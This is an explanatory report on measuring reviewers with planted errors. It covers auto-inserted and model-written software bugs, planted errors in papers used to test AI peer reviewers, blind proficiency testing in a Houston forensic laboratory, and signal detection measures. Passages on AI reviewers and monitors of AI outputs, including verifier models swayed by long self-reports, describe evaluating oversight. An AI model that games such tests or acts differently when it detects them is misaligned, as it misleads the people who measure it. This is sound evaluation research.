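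Each attempt by the tool to plant a bug takes about 15 seconds for a small program and nine minutes for one with two million lines of code. Between 10 and 53 percent of attempts produced a working bug, depending on the program. But the tool makes only one kind of bug, in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory, and its designers doubt that the method will ever produce logic errors.

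"LAVA: Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition" had no accepted measure of realism to use, so it made its own. It checked that the inserted bugs were spread over the whole run of the program and that data reached them by mostly normal routes. It also tested two bug-finding tools on 2,265 inserted bugs, with five hours for each program. Together the tools found 41, so the bugs looked hard to find at the time.

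A few years later, the inserted bugs looked easy to find. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) tested eight fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program endless altered inputs and watch for crashes. Several found most of the same set of bugs within two hours. Some of this success had little to do with skill at finding real bugs. One popular fuzzer found 15 of 861 inserted bugs on its own and 655 when given a list of the constants in the compiled program, because the list included the secret values that triggered the bugs. A newer version of the insertion tool replaced the single trigger value with an equation in three unknowns, but some fuzzers set two of the unknowns to 0 or 1, which made the equation trivial.

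The same programs contained at least 50 known real bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them in 733,000 hours of computing time. Bundt and colleagues explain that this result exaggerates the gap. Most of the real bugs are hard to notice without a memory checker, which the experiment did not use, and all 17 in one program need command-line options that nobody had switched on.

The locations of the bugs are better evidence. In three programs, 172 of the 204 inserted bugs lay at most one step from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two real bugs that needed no memory checker lay at least two functions further in. The tool can insert bugs only in code that its own sample run executed, so they end up close to commonly executed code. The real bugs had also survived years of security testing, so they were the remaining hard-to-find bugs that Isoda thought testers could not imitate.

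*Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) ran two leading static analysers, which examine code without executing it, on 69 versions of one program, each with one of these inserted bugs. Neither analyser reported any of the bugs, although they were easy for fuzzers to find. A planted error therefore has to match real errors in whatever makes a particular reviewer find or miss them, and no planted error is realistic in general.

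### Bugs written by language models

Bugs that a language model writes on request tend to look artificial. Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, compared two ways of producing bugs with an AI agent that edits files and runs commands. When they told the agent to introduce a bug, most of the results were mistakes in keeping track of a program's state or in copying or modifying data. They also asked the agent to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the cases in which it broke an existing test. These accidental bugs were more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that of bugs in human code.

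They were less lifelike in other ways:

| | Real bugs from a public benchmark | Human changes, reversed | Model bugs made on request | Model bugs made by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed, on average | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Net lines changed, on average | 6 | 36 | 12 | 416 |
| Share that the model Claude Sonnet 4 could fix | 71% | 64% | 55% | 41% |

An accidental bug is part of a new feature, so a reviewer has far more to read and the tester can't remove the bug by deleting a line or two. The bottom row is only a rough guide to how hard the bugs are to notice, because the model received a description of each problem before it started.

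Later projects try to draw on real bugs more directly. *SWE-Hub* (2026) has an agent break the agreements between distant parts of a program, where many real failures start. *RXSynth* (2026) screens its bug generators for structural similarity to real bugs before using them. In *SWE-at-Scale*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 13,407 reversed real fixes to turn correct code into faulty code. In a second version, the trained model only describes the change in words, and another model makes it without being told that the result will be a bug. This keeps the second model's bias about what bugs look like from affecting the code.

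Chen and colleagues then showed three software engineers pairs of bugs, one generated and one real, and asked which they would be more likely to meet in practice. The engineers chose the generated bug in 56 percent of cases for the first version and 61 percent for the second. Equally plausible bugs would give a figure of about 50 percent, so the engineers found the generated bugs slightly more realistic than the real ones. This may be because real bugs are often odd and a model reproduces common patterns.

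The generated bugs looked plausible but were harder to fix than the real ones. On their first attempt, four AI models fixed 70 to 97 percent of the real bugs, but only 32 to 48 percent of the generated bugs from the first version and 17 to 37 percent of those from the second. Part of this gap may be because the models saw the real bugs in training, since that benchmark is public.

Both projects keep a generated bug only if it makes at least one existing test fail. This is a sensible way to prove that the bug is real, but it doesn't suit measuring human reviewers well. Most teams run the tests before a person reviews the code, so the bugs that human reviewers need to catch are the ones that pass every test.

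### Deleting what a reader needs

Errors in written work need not be false statements. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten openly available psychology papers to test AI systems that review research. He and Claude, an AI model from the family he later tested, listed 62 types of error, partly from existing checklists, and then spread the 100 errors evenly over them. The types covered statistics, measurement, causal claims and how far the results generalise.

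The first set of errors was so basic that AI models caught them at once, and the test could not separate good reviewers from bad ones. After several rounds, Litvak found that making good errors required deleting text as well as altering it. He removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) required, and the sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

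In the final version, the best system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one of these, he had removed the details of the study's advance registration and the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without these, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

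Deleting a sentence takes little work, is easy to reverse, and leaves no odd wording for a reviewer to notice. But it can leave other traces, because the paper still has the results of the correct calculation, whereas authors who never calculated something properly will usually have strange results as well. A deletion is also less clearly an error. Many honest papers lack a statement about unreported measures, so a reviewer may have noticed the gap and thought it too ordinary to mention.

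The benchmark cannot measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody has checked whether the comments that matched no planted error were right. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more, which may explain part of their lead. Litvak also did not check all 100 errors by hand, and a language model matched the comments to the errors.

Litvak made the errors harder until some systems caught more of them than others, so the 71 percent catch rate is a poor guide to the share of errors an AI reviewer would catch in an ordinary psychology paper.

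### Checking the match before the test

The choice of method depends on the reviewer. Mutants are good enough for comparing automated test suites. For people who read code, historical bugs they don't already know are the best starting point, and testers can add model-written bugs when they need more. Testers mostly have to edit reports and manuscripts by hand, and some of the edits should be deletions. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that developers of coding agents now mix synthetic bugs with real ones for training. A mixture also helps in testing reviewers, because testers can use a few real errors to check whether the artificial ones are about as hard to find.

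Whichever method a tester uses, the types and severities should come from records of real errors. The obvious record is the log of what reviewers caught, but it contains few errors of the kinds they miss. A log of escaped errors, which got past the review and came to light later, supplies those. Used alone, it has the opposite fault. Suppose a team that reviews reports has logged 120 errors and wants to plant 40 (the figures are invented):

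| | Caught in review | Escaped, found later | Planted, based on caught errors | Planted, based on escaped errors | Planted, based on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | 50 | 10 | 24 | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong unit or label | 30 | 6 | 14 | 7 | 12 |
| Missing caveat | 4 | 20 | 2 | 22 | 8 |
| Expected catch rate | | | 80% | 47% | 70% |

The team's reviewers caught 84 of the 120 errors, or 70 percent, and only the sample based on both logs reproduces that rate. A team that wants to find its weak spots rather than measure its overall catch rate may still prefer to plant mostly errors that escaped review.

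Next, experts who won't take the test themselves should try to tell planted errors from real ones, seeing each error in its full context, as the reviewer will. In 50 pairs of one planted and one real error, pure guessing will nearly always give between 18 and 32 correct answers. A score of 33 or more means that something gives the planted errors away, and the tester should ask what it was. In code it may be a variable name that no person would choose, and projected X-ray images have artefacts of their own. A score near 25 is only weak evidence that the planted errors resemble real ones, because experts who can spot the planted error 60 percent of the time will usually score within the range of guessing too. With 200 pairs, they would usually score above it.

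Even a perfect result would not show that the errors are equally hard to find, as the generated bugs of Chen and colleagues illustrate. Testing this requires a pilot in which a few reviewers look for known real errors and planted ones in the same material. The tester then compares the catch rates, ideally for each type of error. To distinguish a catch rate of 60 percent from one of 80 percent fairly reliably, the pilot needs about 80 attempts at real errors and 80 at planted ones. Ten reviewers could provide these by each looking for the same eight real and eight planted errors, but using more errors and fewer reviewers is safer because a set of eight may be unusually easy or hard. If the rates differ, the tester can replace some errors or use the ratio of the rates to correct the estimate.

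### Taking the errors out again

McConnell warns that teams forget to remove planted errors, and this applies to any material that people will use after the test. When planting each error, the tester should record its location, the original text, the new text, its type and severity, and, for software, an input that triggers the fault.

Leaving the original untouched is safer still. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues put each of 69 bugs on its own branch, a separate line of changes in the version-control system, and stored the input that triggers the bug with it. Litvak kept the original papers next to the altered ones, with a log of every round of changes. When Chen and colleagues prepared their training data, they checked that they could apply and reverse each change and that reversing it restored the files exactly. A tester can run the same check before the test starts, when a failure does little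 harm.

Inserting an error can change more than the tester intended, so ticking errors off a list isn't enough. The LAVA tool sometimes created extra bugs by accident, and the bug-finding tools under test found some of them. The researchers had to remove those bugs and rerun the test. Comparing the entire cleaned version with the original would reveal such leftovers.

The drawback of working on a copy is that someone has to transfer reviewers' corrections of real errors to the original without also transferring a planted error. Planted errors can also spread in other ways, such as when a colleague copies a false figure from a test report into a presentation. A record of insertions won't show where the errors have spread, so the tester has to keep the test copy from circulating.

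### Errors that nobody has caught

Even a complete log contains only errors that somebody eventually noticed. If no reviewer, user or auditor has ever caught a certain kind of error, a sample from the log will not include any. The expert comparison and the pilot will not reveal this gap, because the real errors they use come from the same log.

Litvak considers a way to correct for errors that reviewers rarely catch. AI systems would review a random set of ordinary papers, and the tester would apply the seeding estimator to each type of error separately. The estimator fails for any type that no system catches, because it then divides zero by zero, and the papers could contain none of these errors or hundreds. Litvak therefore doubts the correction would work yet.

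His seven uncaught errors show that testers can plant kinds of error that are missing from the log. He could do this because he started from a list of what can go wrong in a study rather than from a record of what reviewers had noticed. Other organisations' incident reports can also suggest errors to plant. A team can also re-examine a few items that have already passed review, far more thoroughly than usual, which may turn up kinds of error that its log lacks. Nobody knows how common such errors are, so a tester who plants them should report their catch rate separately and leave them out of the estimate of how many errors remain.

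## Whether reviewers should know they are being tested

Reviewers usually take more care when they know they are being tested, which makes the measured catch rate wrong even if the planted errors match real ones perfectly. An announced test therefore measures what reviewers are capable of, while a blind test measures their everyday performance.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, which regularly take proficiency tests. An outside body prepares samples whose contents it knows and marks the laboratory's analysis of them. A laboratory that knows which samples are the test can give them to its most experienced analyst, analyse them several times or ask another laboratory to check its results. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that in forensic work, unusual packaging, paperwork and case numbers tend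 to reveal which samples are tests.

An announced test also leaves out intake, storage, hand-overs between departments and the final report to the client, because the sample goes more or less straight to the analyst. Hundl and colleagues give an example from their own laboratory in Houston. The form for a blind drug case had a ticked box requesting a search for fingerprints on the packaging. The supervisor and the analyst both overlooked the tick, and the analyst went ahead with the drug analysis, which ruled out the fingerprint search. A third person now checks for the tick as well. An ordinary announced test in drug chemistry would not have included such a box.

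Comparing scores on announced and blind tests also helps a manager decide how to reduce errors. Suppose analysts get 95 percent right on announced samples and 75 percent on blind ones (the figures are invented). They already know how to do the work, so more training would probably change little, and the manager should look at haste, workload and what happens to samples before they reach the bench. If they get 75 percent on both, training is the obvious remedy.

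### Undisclosed answers

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) require proficiency testing in American clinical laboratories, but the laboratory knows which samples are the test. MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing* describes this testing as the only external indicator of performance that CLIA demands. In the usual arrangement, described in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001), laboratories receive clearly identified samples on a schedule announced in advance. Federal rules require laboratories to handle these samples like patients' specimens and not to send them elsewhere for analysis, instructions that would be unnecessary if nobody could tell the samples apart. Some writers on forensic science still cite these laboratories as an example of federally required blind testing, and people often call a test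 blind when the laboratory merely doesn't know the right answer.

Drug-testing laboratories in the 1980s distinguished between "open" and "blind" testing. In open testing, the laboratory knew it was working on a test sample but not which drug the sample contained, while blind tests came without warning (Los Angeles Times, 1986). Open tests usually showed an accuracy of 90 to 95 percent. Only about half of the country's drug-screening laboratories had enrolled in the two main programmes, and the worst laboratories may well have stayed out.

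### The same laboratories under both conditions

In the 1970s, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) mailed clinical laboratories samples announced as tests and also sent them identical samples disguised as patients' specimens. Most of the laboratories did acceptably on the announced samples, but many did badly on the disguised ones. Hundl and colleagues report that in this study, published in 1977, laboratories had both more false negatives and more false positives on the disguised samples.

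Boone, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts*, similarly concluded from later CDC surveys that good results on mailed samples did not necessarily mean good work on routine specimens. They admitted that blind surveys were hard to conduct but recommended them wherever laboratories and their clients could work out the logistics.

*Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), the best-known CDC study, put blind urine samples into the routine work of 13 laboratories that served methadone clinics. Error rates across the laboratories ranged from 0 to 100 percent on samples containing cocaine and from 11 to 94 percent on those containing barbiturates.

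Later evidence is less alarming. Parsons and colleagues compared open samples with a double-blind procedure in laboratories that measure lead in blood. They concluded that in most cases the differences were too small to matter clinically and would probably not have changed a laboratory's overall score. They still thought that an occasional blind sample might discourage laboratories from giving test samples special care. The earlier and later findings may both be right, because extra care perhaps makes less difference when an instrument measures one metal than when an analyst screens urine for many drugs.

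All these comparisons mix two effects. The analyst gives a disguised sample less attention, but more people also handle it, and any of them can mislabel it or leave it in a warm room. A third group of samples, sent through the clinic like the disguised ones but announced to the analyst as a test, would separate the two effects. If analysts got 95 percent right on mailed samples, 85 percent on announced samples sent through the clinic and 75 percent on disguised ones, handling would account for ten points of the gap and knowing about the test for the other ten.

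Reviewers can also be partly aware of testing, as in Houston, where staff know that some of their cases are tests, but not which ones. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis in which blind testing cuts error rates by as much as 46 percent, depending on the analyst's biases and the penalties for failing. That is an upper figure and not a result from Houston, but a reduction is plausible, since an analyst who thinks any case might be a test has a reason to be careful with all of them. The error rate measured in such a programme may therefore be lower than the rate in a laboratory that doesn't run blind tests.

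### How Houston disguises a test

The Houston Forensic Science Center examines evidence mainly for the city's police and is one of the few forensic laboratories to have published results from blind tests. Its blind testing programme began in September 2015. The Quality Division, which is separate from the sections that do the analysis, runs the programme. Before planting any test cases, the division studied what ordinary submissions look like in each field.

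For each mock case, the division gets a genuine incident number from the police records system, dated close to the supposed offence. It takes a name and date of birth from a website that generates false identities, and an address from an online map. For a drink-driving case, it buys blood with a known alcohol content and removes the vendor's label. For drug cases, it mostly uses drugs that the police were about to destroy. Staff volunteers leave fingerprints on tools and drink cans, and their prints are stored in the local fingerprint database under aliases.

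The mock evidence enters through the police, as real evidence does. Staff record the case in the police evidence system and take the item to the police property room, where it gets a barcode. The division then requests the analysis in the name of a real officer who has agreed to this. It tells the officer about the request afterwards, so that the officer will recognize the case if an analyst phones with a question.

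Since 2017, the laboratory's computer system has been able to hide the tests from everyone outside the Quality Division. Some managers still know about them, because firearms managers make the fired bullets and cartridge cases themselves, and fingerprint managers assign most comparison cases so that no examiner sees the same alias twice. By 2018, the division was aiming for mock cases to make up 5 percent of each section's monthly casework, or about 70 cases a month in all.

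Analysts who suspect they are being tested report it and give their reasons. An analyst who is right receives a coffee-shop gift card, and one who is wrong pays a dollar. Without an arrangement like this, analysts might keep their suspicions to themselves, and the laboratory would still count those tests as blind.

By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 mock cases and recognised 51. Forty of the 901 were second opinions on firearms evidence, and the examiners knew about those. The remaining 861 were meant to be blind:

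| Section | Completed | Recognised | Share recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology (blood and urine) | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
| Fingerprint development | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 861 | 51 | 6% |

Small details revealed which cases were tests. The handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer's, so the division's staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. Several blood kits in one batch had consecutive case numbers. Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples had almost identical spectra. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it.

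One firearms examiner recognised a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun before. Analysts can also identify a test by chance, so a tester should count how often they mistake real cases for tests. If they labelled 6 percent of the tests and 5 percent of the real cases as tests, they would mostly be guessing. In Houston, wrong guesses seem to have been rare, since payments for them totalled only a couple of dollars in the first four years.

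### What to do with recognised tests

If a reviewer recognises a test, it may not have been blind. Whether to drop it from the results depends on when the reviewer recognised it.

Suppose a tester plants one error in each of 100 reports, and the reviewer catches 70. In 20 of those cases the error looks so odd that finding it makes the reviewer suspect a test. If the tester drops those 20 reports, 50 catches out of 80 remain, or 63 percent. But the reviewer found those 20 errors before he suspected anything, so the correct figure is 70 percent. Dropping reports removes only catches here, because a reviewer can't recognise a test by an error he has missed.

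Now suppose that neat handwriting on the cover sheet reveals 20 of the 100 tests before the reviewer starts work. The reviewer checks those reports with special care and finds all 20 errors, as well as 50 of the other 80. The counts are the same as before, but the 70 percent found across all the tests is now too high, and the 63 percent found among the other 80 is the better figure. The tester therefore needs to know what made the reviewer suspicious and when. Houston asks for the reasons, and it would be easy to ask for the time too.

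Even in the second case, dropping the recognised tests is safe only if they were about as hard as the rest. At a Dutch police laboratory, firearms examiners recognised three of 21 blind tests because each of the three requests contained cartridge cases from more than one gun. Laboratories usually avoid mixing guns of the same calibre in one request, since this makes a false match possible. Dropping those three would have removed the tests that gave examiners the most opportunity to make a false match, the most serious kind of mistake.

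The error rate is best reported both with and without the tests that analysts recognised, along with a worst case. Houston rated every completed test satisfactory, so its error rate is zero out of 861 with the recognised tests and zero out of 810 without them. If recognising the test had saved the analyst from a mistake in all 51 cases, the true blind error rate would have been 6 percent overall and 11 percent for seized drugs. That is very unlikely, but the counts alone can't rule it out. Researchers who send actors to doctors face the same choice when a doctor recognises the actor.

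### What counts as a correct answer

With no errors in 810 blind tests, the real error rate is probably below 0.4 percent, if the tests resemble ordinary casework and the marking is strict. Houston's marking was lenient in places. Houston rated the case with the overlooked tick box as satisfactory, along with one in which an analyst captured only some of the text messages on a phone. A section that fails to develop any fingerprints on an object still passes if it applied the right techniques in the right order.

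Counting only passes and failures can also hide a consistent bias. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* (Moral, Hundel and colleagues, 2019) reports results for 317 blind blood samples from the same programme. All 89 samples without alcohol came back negative, and the average results for the other 228 were within the laboratory's margin of uncertainty. But the samples prepared at 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres, the usual legal limit for American drivers, all came back between 0.073 and 0.078, a small shortfall that favours the driver.

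The answer key may be wrong as well. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample while preparing it. Hundl and colleagues trace every unexpected result to preparation rather than analysis. Investigating a surprising answer before blaming the analyst is fair, but expected answers need spot checks too. If the analyst had missed the methamphetamine, the report would have matched the key and the laboratory would have marked it correct.

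### Inconclusive answers

Marking is hardest in firearms work, where an examiner looks at two bullets or two cartridge cases under a microscope and decides whether the same gun fired both. The examiner may identify the gun as the same, eliminate that possibility or call the comparison inconclusive. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report 51 blind cases from Houston between December 2015 and June 2021. Many of the cases contained several items, so they produced hundreds of comparisons:

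| | Comparisons | Correct | Inconclusive | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 194 | 184 | 10 | 0 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 71 | 24 | 47 | 0 |
| Bullets, same gun | 192 | 83 | 109 | 0 |
| Bullets, different guns | 72 | 13 | 59 | 0 |
| Total | 529 | 304 | 225 | 0 |

Examiners never matched items from different guns and never eliminated a true match, but they called 225 comparisons inconclusive. Neuman and colleagues report this as 40.3 percent, but their total includes 29 items that examiners rightly set aside as unsuitable. Of the comparisons where the true answer was "same gun" or "different guns", 42.5 percent were inconclusive.

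Neuman and colleagues don't count inconclusive answers as errors. A bullet may be too damaged to show whether a particular gun fired it, and an examiner who had to choose anyway would sometimes choose wrongly. The researchers compare an inconclusive answer to the detection limit of a chemical test, below which the instrument cannot measure. They made many of the comparisons hard on purpose, so the rate of inconclusive answers may be lower in real casework.

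This is a good reason not to treat every inconclusive answer as a mistake. But if none of them count, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" every time would have a perfect record. Neuman and colleagues concede that such an answer can indicate an error in the process and needs examining. Someone other than the examiner has to determine whether a given pair of bullets held enough information.

Ideally, several experts would judge before the test whether each pair is clear enough for a firm answer, working separately and without knowing the true answer. An inconclusive answer on a pair they judged clear enough would then count as a miss, and a firm answer on a pair they judged too poor would count as overreach, even if it was right. In Houston, the firearms manager usually had an expectation for each pair, but the laboratory did not consistently write it down. Neuman and colleagues recommend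 documenting it.

The table reports inconclusive answers separately for same-gun and different-gun comparisons, which shows a difference that a single rate would hide. Examiners called 66 percent of the cartridge comparisons inconclusive when the guns were different and 5 percent when the gun was the same, a ratio of about thirteen to one. A juror who took "inconclusive" to mean that the evidence pointed neither way would miss that the answer favours the defendant. The ratio is rough, because comparisons from one case share the same guns and the same two examiners. For the same reason, finding no wrong answers in 529 comparisons is weaker evidence of accuracy than it would be if the comparisons were independent. If each case counts once, no wrong answers in 51 cases is compatible with an error in up to about 6 percent of cases.

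### Cost, realism and small laboratories

Materials for blind tests are fairly cheap. In 2018, Houston spent about $30,000 on them, nearly all of it for blood samples. It spent about $28,000 on announced tests from outside suppliers. The announced tests meet the accreditation requirement for proficiency testing, so the blind tests are an extra expense. Labour probably costs more than materials, although Hundl and colleagues don't put a price on it. They report that five people share the work and estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff.

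The laboratory depends on the police to make its blind tests realistic, because they supply the incident numbers, the officers' names and much of the evidence. The tests still cannot cover every step. The laboratory must keep invented DNA profiles out of the national database, so its DNA tests cover only analysis and interpretation. Mock fingerprint cases are limited to property crimes and other non-violent offences, because prints from violent crimes go to state and federal databases that contain the staff's fingerprints under their real names.

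Blind testing is harder for small laboratories. They may have no separate quality division, and an analyst may share an office with the only colleague who could prepare a mock case. They also collect results slowly. A laboratory that completes 40 cases a month, 5 percent of them tests, gets 24 results a year. It would need about 300 tests without an error, which would take more than twelve years, to show with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 1 percent.

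Laboratories could share the work of preparing samples, and Neuman and colleagues want to exchange firearms and fired evidence with others. Each laboratory would still need local paperwork and packaging, because analysts know how their own police force fills in forms and seals envelopes, and could otherwise spot a test.

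## Separating skill from readiness to raise an alarm

A reviewer can raise their catch rate by flagging more items, without getting any better at telling errors from correct work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five AI models check another assistant's restaurant recommendations, each of which either met all the user's requirements or broke exactly one. The models caught nearly every planted error in all conditions. But when a recommendation came with a long account of the assistant's careful checking, they rejected 60 percent of the correct ones, compared with 39 percent without the account. The catch rate rose from 99 to 100 percent, so a tester who looked only at that number would have recorded a tiny improvement.

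In an invented example, two people each review 100 reports with a planted error and 100 clean ones. Reviewer A catches 80 errors and flags 20 clean reports, while Reviewer B catches 90 errors and flags 40 clean reports. B may be better at spotting errors, or may just need less reason to object.

The percentage of correct decisions depends on how many reports contain an error, so it doesn't settle this. A is right about 80 percent of the 200 reports and B about 75 percent. If nine in ten reports had contained an error, A and B, with the same habits, would have been right about 80 and 87 percent of them.

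### Evidence and a threshold

Signal detection theory assumes that every item arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Faulty items arouse more on average, but some clean items arouse more than some faulty ones, because a clean report may contain a strange but correct figure and a faulty one may read smoothly. On a graph of how often each level of suspicion occurs, clean and faulty items form two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with the faulty items' curve further to the right.

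The reviewer sets a threshold on this scale and flags every item above it. The catch rate is the share of faulty items above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items above it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To catch more errors with fewer false alarms, the reviewer has to reduce the overlap between the curves, for instance through training or better tools.

Poor skill and reluctance to raise an alarm need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in their threshold for reporting a fault, and remedies designed for that would fail if the inspectors had become worse at seeing faults. In the 1940s, radiologists were disturbed to learn that they sometimes classified the same X-ray differently,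 partly because they had different thresholds. They were later told to go through all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring AI systems as signal detection and points out that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions influence how people interpret what they notice.

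### Calculating d′ and c

The calculation uses a function called z, which converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84 percent lies below a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. Spreadsheets have this function built in.

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the middles of the two curves in standard deviations:

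$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The response criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the point halfway between them:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{catch rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell faulty items from clean ones. A negative c means the reviewer raises the alarm readily, and a positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to raise it.

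| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 90% |
| z(catch rate) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −0.84 | −0.25 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| c | 0 | −0.51 |

B has the higher catch rate but, by this measure, is slightly worse at telling faulty reports from clean ones. If B became less ready to raise an alarm and flagged only 20 percent of the clean reports, B's catch rate would fall to about 76 percent, below A's 80 percent.

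The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a c of 0 isn't necessarily right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues work this out for 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty. Adding the long accounts would prevent 7 misses and cause 105 extra false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss does at least fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true when screening luggage for bombs, but hardly when recommending restaurants.

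### Clean items that are really clean

To calculate d′, a tester needs a yes-or-no answer about each item and a set of clean items. To compare reviewers, the tester also needs to give them items of comparable difficulty. Ideally the clean items differ from the faulty ones only in the error. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a set of images for checked luggage that comes close to this. Each of 64 bombs appears in eight bags of varying difficulty, and each bag also appears without its bomb. A screener who flags bags because they are cluttered will flag both versions of a cluttered bag, which raises the screener's false-alarm rate. With written work, a tester can get the same effect by giving the original report to half the reviewers and the version with the planted error to the rest.

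An alarm on a clean item may be a real find, so someone has to examine the alarms. The problem is severe in projection software for cabin bags, which logs the discovery of a real weapon in the same way as a false alarm. Suppose 5 of Reviewer A's 20 false alarms turn out to be real errors that the tester had overlooked. The tester should remove those five reports from the clean set, which leaves 15 false alarms in 95 reports, or 16 percent, and raises A's d′ from 1.68 to 1.84. The tester should also remove them from B's results, whether or not B flagged them. The person who examines the alarms shouldn't know which reviewer raised them.

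Catches need a similar check, because a reviewer who flags a report with a planted error may have objected to something else in it. A yes-or-no score would count this as a success. Asking the reviewer what is wrong with the report solves the problem. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues did this, the reviewer named the requirement that the recommendation had broken in 98 percent of the correct rejections.

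### Errors that vary more than clean items do

The formula for d′ assumes that both curves have the same width. But errors often range from glaring to barely visible, which widens the curve for faulty items. The value of d′ then changes with the reviewer's threshold, even if their skill stays the same.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reports a test of this with 31 professional airport screeners. The screeners worked as they would at a checkpoint in half the trials, and in the other half were told to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Ten screeners hardly changed their behaviour, so the researchers analysed the other 21. Under the second instruction, their catch rate for prohibited items familiar from training rose from 79 to 90 percent, and their false-alarm rate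 rose from 9 to 25 percent.

There was no reason for the screeners to have become worse at recognising weapons. They took longer over each bag, and an eye tracker showed that their gaze landed on the prohibited items about as often as before. Yet their average d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01. Sterchi and colleagues think the likely cause is that prohibited items vary so much in how easy they are to recognise. They recommend a measure that allows for curves of different widths:

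$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\;\left[z(\text{catch rate}) - s\,z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

Here s is the width of the clean curve divided by the width of the faulty one. If the widths are equal, s is 1 and the formula gives d′. With s set to 0.6, a value several earlier baggage studies had suggested, the screeners scored 2.03 under the normal instruction and 2.08 under the stricter one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

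This correction can reverse a ranking. With s at 0.6, Reviewer A scores 1.63 and Reviewer B scores 1.74, so B now ranks higher. The order switches at an s of about 0.75, and the two reviewers' catch and false-alarm rates don't show whether the true value is above or below that. For baggage screening, Sterchi and colleagues suggest calculating the score twice, with s at 0.5 and at 1. If the same person scores higher both times, the conclusion is fairly safe. A and B rank differently in the two calculations, so the test hasn't shown who is more skilled. When one reviewer has both more catches and fewer false alarms, the choice of s doesn't affect the ranking, which is why Sterchi and colleagues would always look at the two plain rates first.

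### Confidence ratings and ROC curves

Reviewers can supply the missing information by saying how sure they are. Suppose a third reviewer gives these answers (again invented):

| Answer | 100 faulty reports | 100 clean reports |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly faulty | 50 | 3 |
| Probably faulty | 20 | 12 |
| Probably clean | 15 | 25 |
| Certainly clean | 15 | 60 |

The tester can now work out what would have happened at three thresholds. If the reviewer had flagged only the "certainly faulty" reports, the catch rate would have been 50 percent and the false-alarm rate 3 percent. Adding the "probably faulty" reports raises the catch rate to 70 percent and the false-alarm rate to 15 percent, and flagging everything except "certainly clean" raises them to 85 and 40 percent. The d′ values for these three pairs are 1.88, 1.56 and 1.29, although the reviewer and the answers are the same. After converting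 the rates with z, the three points lie almost on a straight line with a slope of 0.64, which is the s in the formula for d_a.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it measures skill without depending on any single threshold, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals how often a reviewer shown one faulty and one clean report side by side would find the faulty one more suspicious. In the example, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of about 0.83. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that straight lines generally make the area too small. A smooth curve gives about 0.84 here.

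Sterchi and colleagues collected such ratings in a second experiment and could analyse those from 122 screeners. The average slope was 0.54, so the faulty curve was nearly twice as wide as the clean one.

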